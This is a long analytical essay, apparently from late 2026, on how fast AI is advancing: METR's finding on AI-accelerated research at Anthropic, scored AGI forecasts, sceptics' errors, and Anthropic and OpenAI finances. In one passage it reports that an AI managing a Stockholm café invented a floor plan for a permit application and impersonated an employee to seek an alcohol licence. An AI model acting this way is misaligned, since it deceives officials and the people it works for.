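METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out higher spending, the explanation that the economists Imas and Garicano emphasize, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* names increased hiring as another possible cause. AI assistance and higher spending partly overlap as explanations, since running thousands of agents counts as both. But they lead to different forecasts, because better models could keep increasing AI's contribution, while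 no company can keep doubling its budget for long.

OpenAI's account of its own progress is closer to the economists'. In a footnote to its post, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. It adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The footnote covers only pretraining at a different company, so it doesn't contradict METR, but it is a reason not to apply METR's 80% to the whole industry.

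Anthropic redacted the evidence that could help most to decide the question. According to Xataka, the redactions include how progress divides among computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts of future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His reasons are plausible, but outsiders still have to take METR's judgment on trust.

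Little evidence suggests that Anthropic exaggerated how much AI speeds up research. In its August risk report, the company said that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR later concluded that this public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

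#### Agents doing research alone

METR found that most of the speedup came from AI assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important stages of training. OpenAI's March 2028 target requires roughly that ability.

In July, METR tested agents working alone on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run, enough to pay for about a 4% improvement at the human rate. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while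 the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

A similar test inside Anthropic gave a much stronger result. When asked to speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The difference is probably largely because METR's agents started with code in which dozens of contributors had already made the easy improvements. Both results are consistent with models that are very good at known kinds of improvement but still weak at finding new ones, although the models of late 2026 may do better.

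METR's 3.6-month doubling time for task length already includes most of the help AI has given so far, so forecasters who halve it to account for that help are counting it twice. The forecast dates move closer only if progress continues to accelerate. If the pace of progress doubled again every year, agents would reach 99% success on 27-hour tasks between January and July 2028, instead of between September 2028 and December 2029. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that view, which had changed several times during the investigation.

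### The case that something is still missing

Several prominent researchers think language models lack something that none of these remedies supplies. LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate in March 2023. His argument about accumulating errors was part of a broader view that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan, and that learning to predict text will not produce one. Marcus has long argued that neural networks trained on examples don't reliably learn the rules behind them.

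Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and helped establish the case for scaling, so his doubts are harder to dismiss as those of an outsider. He told Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. Models do extremely well on tests, he said, but generalize much worse than people. He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He expected that a system able to learn as people do would arrive within 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045.

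Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability tests, makes a more measured case with Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Together these arguments seriously challenge the companies' timelines. Most of the largest gains have come on tasks where a program can score the result. Extending the trend to the rest of the economy assumes that skill at checkable problems carries over to judgment, or that developers will find a way to score judgment. If neither happens, more computing power could produce systems that surpass human mathematicians but still can't run an office. AI that speeds up AI research would also widen the gap, because it would be fastest at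 improving what it can measure. If these arguments are right, one would expect benchmark scores to be a poor match for results on Epoch's own work, as they are.

Some evidence suggests that the gap can be closed. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks at Anthropic in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The figure is Anthropic's own, and coding is easier to check than most work, but these problems were not neatly defined.

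Sutskever's view that new ideas are needed is also compatible with short timelines. The acceleration Epoch AI measured seems to come from reasoning models, which began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. They were a new method, as he would expect, and arrived less than two years after GPT-4. These trends don't show whether the next new method will come as quickly or take a decade.

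### Sceptical predictions that failed

The sceptics' record should reduce confidence in their forecasts, though not in everything they say. LeCun's claim that errors must accumulate until the output is useless has proved wrong for the systems people now use. Reasoning models don't show self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, which would have supported him. Agents with a checker have also completed very long proofs. His view that language models lack a model of the world doesn't depend on that claim, so it may still be right.

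In late 2024, news outlets declared scaling dead. GPT-4.5's disappointing release in early 2025 seemed to confirm it, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 had. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, reported a different explanation, that developers were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. A training run large enough to continue the old trend would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI's loss figures now favor that explanation. The sceptics were right that pretraining had stalled, but the stall ended with GPT-5.3.

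People who took AI progress seriously also underestimated it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi.

In May 2025, *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, ridiculed the idea that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks lasting more than an hour. Their prediction is harder to score, because the forecast they mocked came close to true for programming but was still clearly false for most other work. A year later, METR put the best model's 50% horizon on software tasks at 16 hours or more, far longer than their tone suggested was possible. But OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026, and even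 in July the best agent produced acceptable work on fewer than one freelance project in six.

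## How earlier forecasts turned out and what forecasters now expect

Marcus and Davis were not alone in underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with several groups' predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take between six and 18 months would have done well.

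The companies do much worse on other scorecards. One way to compare all the forecasts is to divide the time an event took by the time the forecaster predicted it would take. This ratio, the delay factor, is 1 if the forecast was on time, 2 if the event took twice as long as predicted, and 0.5 if it took half as long.

The table applies this to company claims and three other sources. The first is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The second is a survey that researchers answered in December 2024. The third is LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

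| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than any single human | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | Not yet | About 2 and rising |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | Mar 2025 | Sept 2025 | 80% at Anthropic in mid-2026 | Over 2.5 |
| Altman | First agents may "join the workforce" | Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | True of programming by December, of little else | 1 for programming |
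| OpenAI | Research "intern" | Oct 2025 | Sept 2026 | Met, in OpenAI's judgment | 1 |
| *AI 2027* | Milestones for 2025 | Apr 2025 | During 2025 | 65% to 75% of the predicted pace | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| AI researchers | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Dec 2024 | About 2054 | Sept 2026 | 0.06 |
| LEAP experts | 14% on a hard programming benchmark | Late 2025 | End of 2026 | Passed by about the end of 2025 | About 0.1 |

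### Company predictions that have come due

Late in 2024, Musk predicted that AI systems would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard of prominent claims, lists the prediction as missed. Although no agreed test exists for being smarter than any human, and AI now beats nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, Musk himself evidently didn't think the prediction had come true on time. He had defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, and in September 2026 he said that Grok 5, which xAI had not yet released, would be AGI.

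Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't make clear whose code he meant. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Claude was writing 80% of the merged code at Anthropic by the middle of 2026. Anthropic's share is probably among the highest anywhere. Even if Amodei meant only Anthropic's code, his forecast was still unmet about nine months after its deadline, though he was much less wrong about the change itself than about when it would happen.

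Altman's prediction about agents is harder to grade because he wrote only that they "may" join the workforce in 2025. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that in October 2025 people found agents too unreliable to use for anything. In December, tens of thousands of programmers began telling each other that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle substantial projects alone. Altman was therefore right about programming, though only in the last weeks of the year. He had also suggested that agents would materially change what companies produce, but there was little sign of that in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks the whole claim as missed, which seems slightly harsh.

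OpenAI's research "intern" is the AI companies' best result, but OpenAI graded it itself. It used the definition Engadget reported, which leaves people in charge but includes some tasks that take a few days. According to OpenAI's records, agents working alone completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. OpenAI's verdict is defensible, since human interns also fail and need supervision, but it would have been much more convincing from an outside judge using a definition fixed in 2025.

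A forecaster who keeps postponing a deadline may never be recorded as having missed it. A critical commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Amodei predicted something that "sure sounded a lot like AGI" in two to three years, and 20 months later was still predicting it in two to three years. The two predictions may not have described the same thing. The commenter's other example is clearer. Musk said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full self-driving was about a year away, and by 2025 the wait had been about ten times as long as he first forecast. Hassabis, by contrast, has lately moved his predicted dates earlier.

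### Researchers, superforecasters and sceptics

The least accurate forecast in the table came from the researchers. In the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts in August and September 2025 about a slightly easier event, whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. Because assistance counts, the dispute between OpenAI and Buckmaster over who had the central idea doesn't affect the outcome. The experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if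 the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The 10% forecast scores 0.81. Todd, who is far more optimistic about AI than most panelists, had given 7% by December 2027 and scores 0.86.

One surprise like this proves little, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, but the panel's other surprises were mostly in the same direction. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The section has only 15 problems, so the score rose from one solved problem to five. A reader pointed out that the four leading models had previously solved three between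 them, which makes the jump look smaller. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight problems.

In a later round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Experts and superforecasters both predicted about three and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

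The pattern predates LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants had underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters had underestimated it the most. Skill at predicting elections and wars apparently doesn't carry over well to a field changing this fast. Superforecasters tend to start from how often things have happened before, which is usually wise but gives little warning when progress speeds up.

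Some earlier forecasts were close, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, whose median forecasts for 2025 were close on several benchmarks. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, against 80.9%. They were too low on cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%) and expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, covering 32 milestones, and judged their overall predictions "just right" about six years later.

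Todd's account of his own errors helps explain the change. In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as the next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent rise on a logarithmic scale would be from 10% to 20%.

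Sceptics made similar mistakes with more confidence. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Karpathy, who expected agents to need a decade of work because of the march of nines, changed his tone within two months. In December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and compared the new coding agents to a "powerful alien tool". He was talking about programming, so he didn't withdraw his doubts about payroll or medicine.

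Wiblin's essay, recorded in July 2026, expressed careful doubts about AI progress that soon looked dated. He was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, and the Navier–Stokes proof came two months later. He also doubted that the jump in ability with Mythos marked a permanently faster pace. He attributed it to a bigger model and expected similar jumps every year or two, whenever a company trained a new largest model, though he stressed that he had only two data points. METR later concluded that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed since the previous October.

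Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Other doubts haven't been tested yet. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Because the companies have added new training methods and tools as well as scale, even the arrival of AGI might not prove those respondents wrong.

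### How *AI 2027* has fared

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI automates programming in 2027 and reaches superintelligence later that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the contributors, explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other contributors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Many readers nevertheless took the title as the forecast. Eli Lifland, another author, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's detail was deliberate, even though every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written.

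AI progress has been only moderately slower than that fast scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. For instance, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the actual best score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which curve one uses, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

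The 65% average came largely from benchmark scores and data center construction, so it can hide the measure that matters most, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario's rapid finish depends on that speedup, but the authors had estimated progress on it at only 17% of what they predicted, as Second Thoughts pointed out. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mainly to having overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. METR's report on Anthropic has since weakened Second Thoughts' criticism considerably, because it puts the current speedup ahead of the scenario's schedule.

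The authors have changed their dates as new evidence arrived. At the end of December 2025 they published a new model that put fully autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and Kokotajlo gave "around 2030" as his own estimate, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April he had moved his median date for an AI that companies would prefer to all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group returned to 2027. Changing a forecast when new data arrive is reasonable, but two large changes of direction within a year suggest that any one of these dates could be off by years.

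### Why scorecards disagree

AI Forecast Ledger's September 2026 issue counts one hit and four misses among its settled forecasts, while Todd finds the companies nearly right. Both can be correct because they chose different predictions and scored them differently.

The Ledger collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". Such predictions tend to be extreme, which is why people repeat them, and extreme predictions tend to fail. Three of its four misses are predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman with 2025 deadlines. The fourth is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The only hit is the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on. Five cases are also too few to estimate a success rate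 precisely, since one hit in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

The Ledger marks forecasts pass or fail, so one that comes true three months late counts the same as one that never does. It can also grade a different claim from the one the forecaster made. Hinton's forecast was about skill, but the Ledger grades him on employment, citing a 17% rise in the number of US radiologists between 2014 and 2023. He may well have been wrong about skill too, but employment figures can't show whether he was.

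Todd relies mostly on questions with numerical answers, many of them benchmark scores, and benchmarks are where AI has improved fastest. Questions about public opinion would have made forecasters seem to expect too much change. The 421 people in Epoch's survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. An older study of a Metaculus forecasting tournament, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, likewise found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, academic output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

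Todd also has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. OpenAI and *AI 2027*, which graded themselves, have a stake too. The raw numbers still support Todd's main point. The delay factors for company leaders are mostly between 1 and 3, which is late but not absurd, while the large errors among researchers and LEAP experts came from predicting events too late. The Ledger's misses are consistent with this, since a leader whose predictions always come true somewhat late will fail nearly every pass-or-fail test.

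### Applying the delay to 2028

If a forecast of six months really means six to 18 months, the work takes one to three times as long as forecast. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it planned to have an automated researcher by March 2028, 29 months later. Tripling that gives 87 months, so the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and January 2033.

The same evidence supports a much narrower range. Something promised in six months that takes 18 can be counted as taking three times as long as promised or as arriving 12 months late. If company leaders are typically up to a year late, regardless of how far ahead they forecast, the automated researcher would arrive by March 2029. Progress at 65% to 75% of the pace *AI 2027* described would stretch the 29 months to between 39 and 45, which gives a date between January and July 2029. Short-range forecasts are not enough to tell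 whether the delay is fixed or grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, because the two diverge only at longer range.

Long forecasts are also probably worse than short ones by more than simple multiplication implies. Company leaders can see models they haven't released, so part of what they predict for the next six months already exists, but this helps them little over 29 months. All forecasters also become less accurate as they predict further ahead, and OpenAI set its target almost 900 days ahead. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away about as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

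If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, slower growth in computing power could delay it further. Wiblin expects AI companies to be using a large share of the world's new chips by then, so they could no longer expand by taking supply from phones and games. AI that speeds up AI research would counteract this, but nobody knows how strong either effect will be.

The biggest problem is that most resolved predictions concern things that are easy to measure, whereas AGI by most definitions includes work that is hard to measure. Wiblin's examples show how differently AI can perform on the two kinds of work. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified professional tasks, AI graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity,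 but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee while seeking an alcohol license. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. New cafés run by people often fail too, and the AI did far better than earlier models would have. But forecasters can't use a rule based on benchmark forecasts to predict when an AI will run a café well.

### Current AGI dates from independent forecasters

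Independent forecasts for AGI now range from 2027 to the next century, and much of that range comes from differences in what people were asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest published survey of AI researchers, polled 2,778 of them in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it did not give a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, a 69-year gap makes little sense, and at least one of the two answers must be a poor guide to what the respondents believed.

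For LEAP's latest AGI question, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated when more than half of LEAP would agree that such a system exists. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

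At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which they say would let it automate all white-collar work.

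| Forecasters | When asked | What must happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI replaces all researchers at a leading company | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | Plausible in 2028, possibly mid-2030s |
| Epoch's 421 respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Half expected it by 2030 |
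| Metaculus users | By Jan 2026 | AGI | About 2031 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | LEAP's definition, by majority vote | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | LEAP's definition, by majority vote | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

The Metaculus figure is the least certain because it comes from EA Crux Project, a machine-written wiki that is a weak source for exact dates. According to the wiki, Metaculus users thought AGI was 50 years away in 2020 and about five years away by January 2026. Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which AI Forecast Ledger lists as a pending forecast for 2028. That question describes a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video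 game, so an answer to it is weak evidence of whether AI could replace an office worker.

The LEAP dates assume that AGI happens before 2100, so the dates without that assumption are later. A forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of happening by 2050. The experts' 75% point, under the same assumption, is 2065, which means their overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The majority vote could add to the delay, since panelists might take a year or two to agree about a system already on sale.

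The format of a question can matter more than its content. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes how LEAP framed one of its questions and cites an earlier survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. Respondents who gave a percentage had a median of 5%, while those who gave odds, after seeing examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, had a median of one in 15 million. Questions about dates are probably less sensitive to format than questions about tiny probabilities, but a three-year difference between experts and superforecasters is too small to mean much.

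### How far the records separate these dates

Simply correcting current forecasts for past errors produces nonsense. The AI researchers' delay factor for the mathematics problem was 0.06. Applied to the LEAP experts' 24 years, it would put AGI in late 2027, before most of the companies' own dates. Applying Todd's factor of up to 3 to the companies would move the date for OpenAI's researcher to as late as 2033. The pessimists would then have the earlier dates, which is a good reason not to use either factor mechanically.

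LEAP's near-term forecasts look too slow, which counts somewhat against its AGI dates. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. On METR's current trend, that should happen between December 2026 and May 2027, assuming the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons stays near recent values. If so, the experts' date is about three years too late, and their AGI dates may well be too late as well. Superforecasters have also been moving their AGI dates earlier quickly. The comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an earlier survey in which their median date was 2081, though the definitions probably differ.

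But accuracy about benchmarks is a poor guide to who is right about AGI. In Epoch's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch explains that two people can agree on how fast scores will rise and disagree on what the scores mean. For example, Lifland's median date for AGI was at one point about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmarks track progress toward AGI.

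The AI Futures Project has the best record of the groups that describe a whole path to AGI, but its newest date rests heavily on METR's report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single reason for the change. They infer from the report that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. They conclude that their model was wrong, but the 1.7 estimate may instead be too high. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that gain, it would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.24, and the group's forecast would be much less urgent.

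Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge a deeper weakness in their methods. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated programmer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They have since added other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers and how highly it ranks in research judgment. Several of these simpler extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the extrapolations aren't independent, because most of them assume that progress measured at AI companies will continue in a straight line or a smooth curve.

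Different forecasters therefore deserve more weight for different milestones. For automating AI research, which is similar to programming and partly checkable, those who expected fast progress have been much closer to the truth, and a date between 2027 and the early 2030s is reasonable. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is near the early end of that range. For an AI that outperforms strong professionals in every office job at an affordable price, those who expected slower progress deserve more weight than their missed benchmark predictions suggest, because they correctly predicted that jobs and economic output would have changed little by now. A median of 2050 still looks too late, given how often these forecasters have had to move their near-term predictions earlier.

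Better evidence is coming soon. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* made that prediction specific enough to test and argued that it would probably turn out to be wrong. By the end of 2027, it should also be clear whether any leading company would keep its AI over its researchers if it had to give up one of them. If no company would, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about its most important date, even if every benchmark has stayed on trend.

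## How fundraising bears on the forecasts

Company leaders give earlier dates for AGI than almost any other group of forecasters, and they also have the most money at stake in what people believe about it. Critics describe a loop in which a near date persuades investors to put enormous sums into a company before it makes a profit, the company commits the money to chips and data centers, and its supporters then cite the spending as proof that the date is serious.

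Under ordinary financial discounting, AGI is worth more to investors the sooner they expect it. Suppose AGI would be worth $10 trillion to the company that builds it, and investors want a return of 20% a year. That prospect is worth $5.8 trillion today if AGI is three years away, but only $1.6 trillion if it is ten years away. A later date also means more years of losses. OpenAI projects nearly $280 billion of negative cash flow between 2026 and 2030, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* (2026). At that rate, about $56 billion a year, seven more years would cost another $390 billion.

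The second half is weaker, because much of the money belongs to outsiders who may have invested because of those same dates. Some of the investors are also suppliers, which can profit without believing that AGI is close if their investment comes back as orders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that Nvidia, Google and AMD, which all sell AI chips or computing capacity, were among the companies that put $26 billion into Anthropic alongside its public offering. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

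### What the companies are worth, earn and owe

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. It announced a confidential filing on 1 June 2026, released its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. It raised $93.5 billion, including the extra shares the banks bought, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). That beat the record of $85.7 billion set in June by SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February.

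Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially a week after Anthropic. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited results for 2025 leaked, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures. The xAI figures in the table come from a Bloomberg report on its last months as a separate company.

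| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.2 trillion, or $1.6 trillion fully diluted (Nov 2026) | $852 billion (Mar 2026); reportedly seeking $1.25 trillion | About $1.75 trillion at listing |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026; $16.8 billion in the third quarter | $13.1 billion in 2025; $50 billion a year by Oct 2026 | xAI: $107 million in the third quarter of 2025 |
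| Loss | Operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 | Operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 | xAI: net loss of $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Computing | Commitments of $800 billion to $900 billion | About $600 billion of spending by 2030 (Feb 2026) | $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers |
| Share offering | Nov 2026 | 2027 at the earliest | June 2026 |

The "fully diluted" valuation also counts shares that people have the right to acquire later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026) puts OpenAI's March round at $110 billion and its valuation at $840 billion, while SmartAsset gives $122 billion and $852 billion. Either way, OpenAI was worth $730 billion before the new money, so the round probably just grew. The $600 billion for OpenAI is the figure it was giving investors in February, according to CNBC. Three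 months earlier, Altman had spoken of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Critics of AI spending could easily misuse Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the value of what it owed the noteholders rose with the company's value. The operating loss was far smaller and had shrunk from $2.1 billion a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026).

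The computing commitments are also less alarming than they look from the largest totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that at least $265.6 billion is fixed or guaranteed through June 2030. The totals of $800 billion or $900 billion probably include later years and conditional purchases. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Together with $93.5 billion from the offering and $26 billion from the private sale, that would cover about 95% of the fixed amount before any income from customers. Anthropic can probably meet its firm obligations without AGI, but its larger plans require revenue to keep growing very quickly.

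Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is running. That is about $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The contract complicates the picture of rival companies promoting their own technology, because it gives Musk, who runs SpaceX, a financial interest in demand for AI computing even if Grok never reaches AGI.

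### What the fall in AI shares shows

Investors sharply lowered their valuations of Anthropic in the autumn. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but cut that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4%, and the valuations under discussion dropped to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion. Anthropic priced its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17, and were trading at $87.28 the next day.

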